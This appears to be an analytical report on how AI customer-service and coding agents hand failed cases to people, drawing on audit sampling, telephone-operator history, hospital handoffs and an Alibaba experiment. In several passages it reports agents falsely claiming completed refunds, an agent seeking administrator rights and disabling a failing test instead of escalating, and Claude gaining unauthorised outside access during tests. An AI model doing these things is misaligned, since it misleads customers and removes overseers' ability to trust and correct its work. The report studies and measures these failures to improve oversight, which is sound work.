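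Software outside the agent can alert a person sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of a testing environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This doesn't require the agent to decide to escalate, but it works only if the classifier recognises the attempt.

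### Random checks of completed cases

Because a silent failure looks like a success, a company has to search for it among the cases its agent has marked as complete. The simplest way is to pick some at random and have a person check them. If 1 percent of completed cases are silent failures, the chance that a sample of n cases contains none is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the company needs

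1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n = 299.

At five minutes each, 299 checks take about 25 hours. The company could spread them over a week, at 43 a day, if it could accept finding out about a problem a few days later.

This calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, the company needs 598 cases for the same chance of finding one. A sample of all cases may also include too few of a particular kind. If 5 percent of cases are refunds, a sample of 299 contains only about 15, far too few to reliably detect a 1 percent failure rate in refunds. A company that worries most about refunds would need a separate sample of 299 refunds.

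If the company finds one failure in 299 cases, the true rate could still be well below 1 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, there is a 26 percent chance that 299 cases will include at least one failure. To estimate a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, the company would have to check about 1,500 cases.

Random checks also help few customers directly. In the staffing example, the agent completes about 9,500 cases a day, so a 1 percent silent failure rate means about 95 failures a day. If staff check 299 of those cases, they find about three of the failures. The other 92 or so customers still have the wrong result, though the company now knows it has a problem to look for.

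Random samples are almost useless for finding rare and serious events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. It had missed some transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found no other incident as serious. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the four.

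### Choosing which cases to check

A company can find more silent failures with the same effort if software picks out the suspicious cases. Advani trained a simple statistical model on the words in the τ²-Bench runs. By flagging 10 percent of the runs, the model caught 72 percent of the false successes. The best of five language models asked to judge the same runs caught 13 percent.

The language models tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of success. Giving them the full task specification, which the agent never saw, did not help. None of the five is among today's strongest models, so a newer judge might do better. Advani's detector is also sensitive to tone, and about a fifth to a quarter of its verdicts changed when agents' admissions of failure were reworded to sound confident.

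About half of the runs that the detector flagged were false successes, but false successes were much more common in the benchmark than in the staffing example. In that example, 95 of 9,500 completed cases are silent failures, so flagging 10 percent would mean 950 checks a day. If the detector still caught 72 percent of the failures, staff would find 68, and about 13 of every 14 flags would be false alarms. Checking 950 cases at random would find only nine or ten failures.

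The detector cannot replace random checks. A detector trained on airline cases did poorly on the shop's cases, and vice versa, until Advani added 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind of outcome. If 1 percent of cases fail silently, a company would have to check about 5,000 random cases to collect 50 silent failures for training.

### Checking the result itself

A more direct remedy is to compare what the agent says with what happened. When an agent reports a refund, ordinary code can search the payment system for a refund with the right order number and amount. If there is none, the code reopens the case and sends it to a person. This costs very little, so a company can check every refund instead of a sample.

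The check catches an agent that claims a refund it never made, but it may miss one that refunds the wrong order or pays a customer who was not entitled to a refund. τ²-Bench can catch these mistakes because it specifies the correct result of every case in advance, which a company cannot do for real customers. The counters in telephone exchanges had a similar limit because they counted wrong numbers as completed calls. When an agent only gives advice, there may be no record to check it against.

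### Reports from customers

Customers can catch mistakes that code misses, because they know what they asked for. How soon they notice depends on the task. Someone whose telephone still does not work can say so before the conversation ends, while someone waiting for a refund may not suspect anything for a week. A customer may never find out that the agent was wrong to say an item could not be returned. Some of the people affected are not customers, like the police who received the false tip.

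The company therefore cannot tell from complaints alone how common silent failures are. If 24 customers complain in a day, they could be nearly all of those affected or a small minority. If a random check puts the failure rate at about 1 percent, or 95 cases a day, roughly three-quarters of the failures are going unreported. The company could then write to customers a few days after each refund to ask whether the money has arrived, and give those who say no a direct way to reach a person.

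## What the person knows when the case arrives

A person who takes over a case from an agent needs to know its history and what can still be done about it. A telephone operator could usually learn all she needed by looking at a lamp on her console and asking the caller one question.

### A collect call in 1970

Jaeger and Joel (1970), in *The Bell System Technical Journal*, explain how calls passed through TSPS, the Bell System's computer-controlled consoles. The designers wanted to leave operators only the work that needed judgement. The computer recorded numbers, timed calls and worked out the charge, according to a later article in the same journal.

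To make a collect call from a home telephone, the caller dialled 0, then the area code and number. *Telephone Communication Systems* (1970), a Western Electric training text, gives 0 as the prefix for collect, person-to-person, credit card and other calls that needed an operator.

The local exchange passed the call to the TSPS, and the computer stored the digits as they arrived. It then signalled the exchange to send the caller's number, with a code showing whether the call came from a payphone and which prefix the caller had dialled. The computer looked for a free operator only when it had both numbers. While she spoke to the caller, the computer was sending the dialled number towards the other city.

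The operator heard a short tone in her headset, and a lamp lit up. The lamp showed that the call came from an ordinary telephone and that the caller had dialled 0 and a full number. It did not show what kind of help the caller wanted, so she asked. When the caller said it was a collect call and gave a name, she pressed the key for that type of call. She did not need to key in either telephone number, but she could press a key to display them.

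She stayed on the line while the other telephone rang, and another lamp went out when somebody answered. She asked whether that person would pay. If so, she pressed one key to start the timing and another to release her console. The timing key flashed if she had forgotten to enter the type of call, which the computer needed for the bill. Charging began when she left the call. The computer then monitored the line until the conversation ended and wrote the bill to magnetic tape.

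The operator had therefore added only two facts to the record: the type of call and the other person's consent. No earlier attempt had changed anything she had to find out about or undo.

Even when the equipment failed, the operator usually didn't need to know what had already happened on the call. In a companion article, Kettley, Pasternak and Sikorsky describe what happened on some lines when the dialled number arrived garbled. The system treated the call as if the caller had dialled only 0, and an operator asked for the number. Starting again was easy because the caller was still on the line and knew the number.

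A long payphone call could pass through three operators. The first checked the opening deposit, the second told the caller that the time paid for had run out, and the third collected the balance at the end. They were unlikely to be the same person, but this hardly mattered because the system indicated what stage the call had reached, and the third operator's console displayed the extra minutes and the amount due.

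### A collect call shared by two operators

TSPS consoles could not store names, because they had no letter keys and their displays showed little besides numbers. An operator who took over a collect call halfway through would have had to ask for the caller's name again. The system in AT&T's patent *More Efficient Call Handling for Operator Assistance Calls*, granted in February 1990, let one operator start a collect call and another finish it without asking for the name again.

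The first operator entered the caller's name, the type of call and the billing details, and the system checked whether the number could accept a collect charge. If somebody answered, the call joined a high-priority queue for the next free operator, and the system could play an announcement while the call waited. The second operator could immediately ask whether the person who answered would pay. The system kept the caller muted until the operator connected the two parties, so they could not exchange a message for free.

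On a person-to-person call, the first operator recorded the name of the person the caller wanted to reach. If the call was also collect, she recorded the caller's name as well. The inventors expected the second operator to work faster because she did not have to question the caller again, but the patent gives no measurements.

Every collect call needed the same facts, so the designers could decide in advance which ones to pass on, and they could add others when operators needed them. *Stored Program Controlled Network* describes a check that let a TSPS operator find out whether a particular number accepted collect charges. The routine was much the same decades later. Telecom Informer's *Operator, May I Help You?* (2009) describes a database check, a request for the caller's name, and an operator who rang the number and asked whether someone there would pay.

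### What a person inherits from an agent

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a desk arrived broken. The customer asks for a replacement at a new address, then decides on a refund instead. Over 40 steps, the agent orders the replacement, changes the address on the account, cancels the replacement and promises the money within three days. The refund tool then times out twice, and the agent escalates.

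The person who takes the case has to find out which request still stands and whether the cancellation reached the warehouse. They also have to check the payment system, because a timeout does not show whether a refund went through, and retrying could pay the customer twice. The new address may affect other orders. The customer already has a promise of three days, which company policy may not allow. The person also needs to know what the agent verified and what it assumed, such as whether it saw a photograph of the damage.

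| What the next person needs to know | Collect call | Refund case after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The request | One of a few types, settled by one question | Changed during the conversation |
| Changes already made | None that matter if the call starts again | A replacement order, a cancellation, a new address and perhaps one or two refunds |
| Promises | None | Money within three days |
| Reason for the handoff | The caller dialled 0 | Two timeouts, cause unknown |
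| What is still possible | Connect the call or end it | Depends on the warehouse, the payment system and company policy |
| Where to find missing facts | Ask the caller | The customer knows only some of them |

Agents often do a lot of work before they stop, even when they have no chance of finishing. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repair tasks and introduced faults such as a write-protected folder. When only outside help could remove the fault, agents had enough evidence to know this after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls if they had no tool for requesting help, and 17.5 if they had one.

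The extra steps an agent takes when it is blocked can leave changes that somebody has to find. One agent could not edit a protected folder, so it tried to gain administrator rights, edited a copy of the code and disabled the failing test. It never escalated the problem. If it had, but had reported only the locked folder, a programmer could have unlocked the folder without noticing that the test no longer ran.

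Reconstructing a case also takes staff time. In the earlier staffing example, six people handled 500 escalated cases a day at five minutes each. If they needed three more minutes per case to work out what the agent had done, that would add 25 hours of work a day, and the company would need ten people.

### What a handoff should contain

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) proposes a handoff package with five parts: the original goal, the progress so far, the reason for escalating, the saved state and suggested next steps. The saved state is a copy of the task at the point where the agent stopped, so work can continue from there.

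For the broken desk, the goal would have to include the customer's change of mind, and the progress would list the cancelled replacement, the new address and the promise. "Refund tool timed out twice" is a much more useful reason than "could not complete request" because it points to the payment system. The suggested next step would be to check for a completed refund before issuing another.

Shahid and colleagues propose a similar structured record in their standard for work shared by people and agents. The record gives the task's status, the next action, whatever is blocking progress and the policy limits that apply. For example, if refunds above $300 need a manager's approval, a support worker who isn't told this may follow a suggestion that neither the worker nor the agent has authority to carry out.

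Chen and colleagues' tickets also include a resume condition, an observable sign that work can continue. For the locked folder, the condition might be that the agent's account can write to the files. The condition helps when one person fixes the obstacle and someone else, or the agent, finishes the task.

Sometimes the agent needs only a decision, as at an approval gate. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent whose plan is too risky waits while a human approver considers a summary of the plan. The approver needs to know the proposed action, its likely effects and the reason for the review, but does not have to finish the task. This most closely resembles the collect call, where the operator obtained consent and left. An approval gate works only if the summary includes everything that might lead the approver to refuse.

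### A full log or a summary

The company also has to choose whether to give the person the full log, a summary written by the agent, or both. The log contains every message and tool call, including the dead ends, so an important fact may be hard to find. A summary is quicker to read, but the agent decides what goes into it.

An agent that has misunderstood a case will probably summarise it wrongly. Advani's study of false success showed that agents often claim to have completed actions that they have not. If an agent's summary includes a refund that the agent never issued, the person may tell the customer to wait for money that is not coming.

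A summary can also weaken a rule without stating anything plainly false. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes an experiment on this risk. One model reads the full record of a request that lacks a required approval, another writes a handoff, and a third chooses an action without seeing the full policy. In the baseline condition, the third model must choose a permitted alternative if the handoff states a clear block or a duty to check for approval, but it may proceed if the handoff gives only a caveat. Changing "needs approval" to "approval may be needed" could therefore allow a forbidden action.

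Passing on only the latest part of the log is a compromise. *LEASH* (2026), a system for handing computer tasks from a weaker model to a stronger one, keeps up to six recent steps by default. These might show why an agent is stuck, but they would probably leave out a promise made early in a 40-step case.

How much a person should read depends partly on the cost of a mistake. In the earlier examples, a five-minute review cost $4, or 80 cents a minute. Suppose the full log takes six minutes longer to read than a summary, which adds $4.80. Reading the log then pays for itself only if it prevents an error in more than 12 percent of cases when an error costs $40, or more than 1.2 percent when an error costs $400.

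It is better to have ordinary code write the parts of the handoff that don't require judgement. The code can list every record the agent changed, with the old and new values, and mark each tool call as successful, failed or unknown. The agent then explains what the customer wants and why it stopped, with links to the relevant messages. Shahid and colleagues' standard keeps a log in which software can add entries but not alter old ones, so a reader can check the agent's account against it. TSPS divided the work similarly. The computer recorded the numbers and times, and the operator entered what she had learned by talking to people.

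### How good agents' handoffs are

Chen and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to rate whether recipients could act immediately on the tickets that agents wrote when asking for help. Of 3,149 tickets, it rated 74.1 percent sufficient and 25.9 percent partly sufficient.

Nearly every ticket fully described the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7 percent gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as what it had already changed or tested. This may not matter much if the recipient only has to unlock a folder, but someone who has to finish the repair needs that information.

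Models that frequently escalated did not always write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ticket in 82.0 percent of the runs that needed outside help, but only 52.7 percent of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder-30B submitted one in only 19.7 percent of such runs, but 86.9 percent of its tickets were sufficient. A company that measures only how often its agent escalates would miss this difference.

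The ratings probably overstate how useful the tickets were. The judge saw the task and the ticket but not the agent's log, so it could not check whether a clear account of progress was true or omitted a disabled test. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also one of the eight models in the study, and it rated its own tickets highest, although it was not told which model wrote each one. The published percentages imply that it rated roughly 330 tickets sufficient even though their accounts of progress were incomplete.

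In a further experiment, software outside the agent reminded it to review what work was still possible and offered a ticket template prefilled with the errors and attempted commands. The share of blocked runs in which Qwen3-Coder-30B escalated rose from 16.3 to 42.5 percent, and the share of tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. But after each accepted escalation, a script removed the obstacle and the same agent continued with its history intact, so the experiment supports escalating more often without testing whether a person could have used the tickets.

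Commercial products already pass on context. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes three examples. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables to a human representative. Intercom's Fin lets a company add an AI-generated summary of what the agent tried. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email history, and the representative replies in the same thread.

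Zhu and colleagues found no documentation that Microsoft or Intercom tests whether the recipient has understood the case, and they say Salesforce's transfer does not establish this either. Their paper proposes a design and does not systematically review the whole market. The companies may run tests they do not describe in their product documentation.

None of these works measured whether a better handoff reduced repeated questions, handling time or mistakes by the person who took over. A company could test this by giving staff the full log for some cases, chosen at random, and a structured summary with access to the log for the others. It could then compare how often staff asked for information the customer had already given, how long they took and how many cases customers reopened.

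Suppose customers reopen 10 percent of escalated cases and a better handoff would cut this to 8 percent. A trial comparing the two handoffs would need about 3,200 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 500 escalations a day, this would take about 13 days.

### Handoffs between hospital doctors

Better evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at the end of a shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a method called I-PASS in children's units at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada.

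The name stands for five steps. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. In the fifth step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points and asks questions.

The researchers compared six months before the programme with six months after it at each hospital, covering 10,740 admissions. Nurses searched medical records and other reports for possible errors. Doctors then classified these possible errors without knowing which period each came from.

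| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Unpreventable harm changed only slightly, and that change could easily have been chance. Better communication should not affect unpreventable harm, but healthier patients in the second period would probably have had less of it, so healthier patients are a less likely explanation for the improvement. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

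The study had no control group, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the fall in errors. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme combined the five-step format with training, observation with feedback and a campaign to keep doctors using the method, so the results support the programme as a whole. The format alone might have reduced errors less.

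The comparison with AI agents is also limited in other ways. In the hospitals, both people were trained doctors, and the one leaving had usually not failed at anything. The doctor taking over treated similar patients every day, whereas someone who sees only an agent's failures may be out of practice. A doctor going home may not be available for questions after the handoff. An agent can be, but it may repeat the same mistake in its answers. A company therefore can't use the 23 percent reduction to estimate how many errors it could prevent.

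The fifth step of I-PASS could be a useful addition to the packages that Roitman and others propose. An agent can supply the first four steps in writing, but only the recipient can do the fifth. Zhu and colleagues recommend a version of it, in which the people taking over explain the scope of the work, apply what they have learned and identify open questions. Zhu and colleagues also warn that such checks take time and that someone can repeat the main points correctly without fully understanding them.

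A support worker can do a shorter version with the customer by asking, "You want a refund for the desk and no longer want a replacement. Is that right?" If this takes 20 seconds, it adds about three hours of work across 500 cases a day. The customer can correct a misunderstood request, but the support worker still has to check the payment system to see whether either refund went through.

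## How well people repair the failures they are sent

Even a complete handoff is useful only if the person who receives it can repair the failure. The exceptions-only rule sends people the hardest cases and takes away the easy ones that would have taught them the job and kept them in practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to automate them away. This left operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which might be an arbitrary collection.

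Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator could move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overcorrected and made it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who had only been watching might perform like a beginner. Operators' knowledge of the plant faded too, because people recall most easily what they use often.

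Operators also had to know what the process was doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who had to take over in an emergency did not have that time and would probably have to take unusual actions to deal with the fault. The operator therefore needed more skill than usual, despite being out of practice.

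The first automated plants could rely on people who had once run them by hand, but later plant operators would not have that experience. Telephone companies may have had the same temporary advantage, since the operators who remained after the change to dialling were older on average.

Bainbridge's argument only partly fits customer service. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Each of the six people in the earlier staffing example handles more than 80 escalated cases a day, so they would soon be good at the common exceptions. But they would rarely see an ordinary refund, which could make it harder to notice what is odd about a failed one, and new recruits would have no easy cases to learn from. Her argument applies better to an exception that comes up twice a year, which is much closer to the emergencies she had in mind.

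### The out-of-the-loop problem

People are "out of the loop" when they watch or approve an automated system's work instead of doing it themselves. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, warn that such people may miss changes, trust the system too much, lose track of what is happening and lose the skill to take over. In their example, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific used the rudder to make up for a failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed as well. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. An AI agent that spends 40 steps working around an obstacle can similarly hide a growing problem.

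Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the effect by having people carry out a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of AI, which took over varying amounts of the work. When the expert system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. The researchers concluded that people had most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working with the information to passively receiving it. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, add that people who had kept more of the work stayed more aware and were better able to do the task by hand.

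Kaber and Endsley then compared ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. According to Willems and Heiney, a 1999 study by the same two researchers found that people recovered better from a failure if they had still been doing part of the task, and worse if they had been able to line up actions in advance for the computer to carry out.

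These results favour keeping people involved, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies of partial automation as having somewhat mixed results. In Willems and Heiney's experiment, 16 professional air traffic controllers generally became less aware of the traffic as automation increased, and their workload rose. Yet where expert observers saw a difference in performance, the controllers did better with more automation. The controllers were new to the software, and the experiment was not designed to test software failures, which is when lost awareness should matter most.

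People may also fail to notice that they have lost track. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) cites a review of 37 studies in which people's estimates of their own awareness were only very weakly related to how aware they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent thought the car's autopilot improved their awareness, and 45 percent said it had made them more complacent.

A support worker has an advantage over a pilot, because a refund can usually be delayed while the worker reads the record. But the customer has to wait during that time, and may already be annoyed.

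### The Alibaba experiment

The best evidence on how people repair an AI agent's failures comes from Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran there in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 text chats.

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to use an AI agent and 345 to a control group that answered every chat without one. Nobody used the agent in the first two weeks of August. The 302 workers had it from 15 to 31 August, and the researchers compared how much each group's results changed between the two periods.

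The agent took on only standard requests, many of them about payments. These requests made up 5.8 percent of all chats, and workers answered the rest themselves. A worker was assigned to each of the agent's chats and could watch it and take over at any time. Two programs monitored the chat, one for signs of frustration in the customer's messages and the other for requests that had gone beyond what the agent could do, and either could pass the chat to the worker.

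Workers in the experiment could step in before the agent failed, and they spent most of their time on chats the agent never handled, so they were not working only on exceptions. The experiment therefore measures how well people who keep in practice on ordinary chats repair an agent's failures. People who saw only failures might do better or worse.

Wang and colleagues measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and how the customer rated the service from 1 to 5. For standard requests, chats became about 15 percent shorter when workers had the agent (a coefficient of −0.168 on the natural logarithm of duration). Repeat contacts did not clearly change, but ratings fell by 0.41 points.

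To find out where the ratings fell, the researchers divided 11,069 of the agent's chats into four groups and matched each with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone. About 65 percent of the agent's chats had gone to a person.

| What happened to the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the request was beyond the agent | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
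| Emotional escalation: the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Early takeover: the worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points | Down 0.52 |
| No escalation: the agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

After a technical escalation, people repaired the failure about as well as if they had handled the chat from the start. The estimated change in ratings was almost zero, with a margin of error of just under 0.2 points either way, so a large loss is unlikely. This favors the exceptions-only rule, since technical escalations were by far the most common kind.

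The AI agent's unfinished attempt does not seem to have saved workers much work. After taking over a technical escalation, they had an average of 5.5 exchanges with the customer, compared with 7.2 in an average Taobao chat from start to finish, though the two kinds of chat differ in other ways.

Emotional escalations went much worse. The chats were about 50% longer than those in the control group (a coefficient of 0.408), more customers came back with the same problem, and customers gave much lower ratings.

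Early takeovers had better results than emotional escalations, most clearly in repeat contacts, where the two groups' results differ by about nine percentage points. The 0.4-point difference in ratings is less certain because, judging by the margins of error, a gap of that size could arise by chance about one time in nine. The fall in repeat contacts compared with the control group is also uncertain.

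Chats that the agent finished alone were four times as common as emotional escalations, and their ratings fell by nearly as much. Weighting each group's change by its share of chats gives an average loss of 0.45 points. The chats that the agent finished alone account for 0.30 points of that, or about two-thirds, so a company that studied only its escalations would miss most of the loss.

Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated, because these customers came back no more often than those whom people had helped. That seems plausible, but customers who give up do not come back either, so some of these chats may have been silent failures.

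### Workers' effort with frustrated customers

Wang and colleagues also examined what workers did after taking over, by counting messages and having a language model rate the workers' replies. On a sample of 500 chats, the model's ratings matched those of trained people more than 90 percent of the time.

| After the worker took over | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Early takeover |
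|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

In emotional cases, workers asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but expressed about as much empathy as workers in the other groups. The researchers interpret this as learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail.

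Some of these measures are weak evidence of low effort. A one-second difference in delay could easily be chance. The worker's share of exchanges was bound to be lower, because emotional escalations came later in the chat. Dividing the workers' average number of exchanges by their share suggests that customers had about seven exchanges with the agent before an emotional escalation, compared with about three before a technical one. The differences in messages and initiative are stronger evidence, but a customer who is about to leave gives a worker less chance to ask questions.

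Pay may have contributed too. Alibaba paid Taobao's gig workers by the chat. The paper describes a bonus for quality on the chats they handled themselves, but mentions only volume for the standard requests. If those requests carried no bonus, a worker had little financial reason to spend longer on an angry customer. Alibaba could have tested this by paying the bonus on escalated chats as well.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

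Alibaba assigned workers at random, so the overall results for standard requests and for other chats are strong evidence. The comparison of the four groups is weaker evidence because chats were not randomly assigned to those groups.

The researchers matched chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past results, and the sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message, but they could not match on what happened later. A chat counted as an emotional escalation only if the customer became frustrated, whereas its match in the control group only had to start in a similar way. Some of the frustrated customers would have been difficult for a person too, so part of the 0.93-point loss is probably due to harder customers rather than to the agent or a late takeover.

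The evidence on early takeovers has a similar problem. Workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked the ones they thought they could save, so the experiment can't show that taking over every troubled chat earlier would work equally well.

Some samples are also small. Only about 17 percent of chats received a rating, so the result for emotional escalations depends on 446 ratings, including those in the control group, and the result for early takeovers on 418. The agent dates from 2024, and a current one would probably fail less often and might notice frustration sooner. Salaried employees might also respond differently from the study's gig workers, who typically handled three chats at once.

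### The chats that workers handled themselves

Workers who had the agent did slightly better on the chats it took no part in. Ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points compared with the control group, and the chats became about 2 percent shorter.

The workers seem to have had more attention for the chats they handled themselves. Alibaba's system sent them as many simultaneous chats as before, but the agent now wrote the replies in some of them. Workers switched away from each of their own chats slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds elsewhere. A company might lose this benefit if it gave its staff more chats because the agent was helping.

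The gain was small, but it applied to 94 percent of chats, so it more than offset the loss on the agent's chats. Average ratings across all chats rose by 0.055 points, which could be chance. If both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would start to fall once the agent was responsible for more than about 18 percent of chats. They probably wouldn't, because more help from the agent would also free more of the workers' attention.

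### Loss of skill

Alibaba's experiment was too short to show whether people lose skill when an agent takes over part of their work. Medicine provides a more direct test, because some doctors who look for growths in the bowel now use AI that highlights suspicious areas on the screen.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors in Poland had become worse at finding growths without AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the study covered 1,443 examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards.

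The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors or patients. Patients might have differed between the periods, and doctors may have examined different kinds of cases with AI than without it. The review treats the result as an early signal.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

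| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. Their rate still looked higher once they no longer had it, but the increase almost disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. The trial therefore found no measurable gain or loss of skill.

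The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found an association between training with AI and better results when doctors later worked independently, but they studied only six doctors.

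The doctors in all these studies still carried out the examinations themselves. Under an exceptions-only rule, support workers would stop handling ordinary requests, so they could lose more skill. But a refund requires less dexterity than a bowel examination, and a worker who has forgotten a procedure can look it up. The medical evidence gives companies a good reason to measure skill loss, but it doesn't provide a useful estimate of how large the loss would be.

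### Strain on people who handle only exceptions

Wang and colleagues expect that workers who handled only escalations would face a constant stream of frustrated customers and might become emotionally exhausted. They did not measure strain, and nobody in their experiment had such a job.

Their figures do show how much the work could change if people handled only escalations. Emotional escalations made up about 13 percent of the chats that workers took over from the agent, so someone who handled 83 escalations a day, as in the staffing example, would receive about 11 customers whom the monitoring program had flagged as frustrated or doubtful. Alibaba's workers had a mixed job, in which about one chat in 200 was an emotional escalation, so someone with the same number of chats would receive one every two or three days. The difference in the number of upset customers would be smaller, because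 ordinary chats also include angry customers. Complaints alone made up about 7 percent of Taobao's chats during the experiment.

How stressful the work is may also depend on how much the person can do about each case. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, in which plant operators reported less stress and better health when information was coherent and the process was easy to control. Operators with more varied activities felt a greater sense of achievement. These are correlations from a very different job, but they suggest that an angry customer would be less stressful for a support worker who has a clear record of the case and can issue a refund than for one who can only apologise.

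A company could check for strain by comparing staff who handle only escalations with staff who do mixed work. It could measure sick leave, resignations and the quality of replies late in a shift. It would need to assign people to the two jobs at random, or at least avoid giving the escalations to its toughest employees.

### Specialised or mixed roles

Wang and colleagues compare two ways to organise the work. A company can have one group supervise the agent and repair its failures while another handles everything else, or it can have everyone do both, as Alibaba did.

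Specialists might notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly, because they would have no other customers to attend to. But they could also face more strain and lose touch with ordinary problems. People with mixed duties keep up their general skills, but they may be busy with another customer when one of the agent's chats starts to go wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither arrangement is better in every respect.

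The experiment shows that mixed duties can work well for technical failures and can improve the rest of the service. It does not show that specialists would have done worse, because all the workers with the agent had mixed duties. A company with many angry escalations could reasonably try specialists, perhaps rotating them every few weeks so that nobody does only that job for long.

### Keeping people in practice

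Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators may want this anyway. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

In customer service, this would mean keeping staff in practice by giving them some routine requests that the agent could have handled. If everyone in the staffing example spent one hour of each seven-hour shift on routine requests, the company would need seven people instead of six. Together they would handle 84 routine requests a day.

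If the company chose those 84 requests at random before they reached the agent, the spending would also let it compare how often those customers came back with how often the agent's customers did. Alibaba's control group allowed the same kind of comparison, which revealed the fall in ratings among chats that nobody had escalated.

Recruits need routine work more than experienced staff do. A company could start them on ordinary requests and add escalations gradually, though it would be paying people to do work that the agent does more cheaply. Hiring only people trained elsewhere avoids that cost for as long as other companies keep training recruits.

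Support teams could also practise on past escalations whose outcomes they know. Bainbridge recommended simulators for skills that operators could not practise on the real process. But simulators can't cover failures that nobody has thought of, and for those she advised teaching general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Taobao's workers were in a similar position, because they still had to follow standard procedures after the agent had failed.

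### The cost of taking over earlier

The Alibaba results suggest that a company should try to reach frustrated customers sooner. It could ask staff to watch the agent's chats more closely, but Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Staff who watch chats also have less time for other customers.

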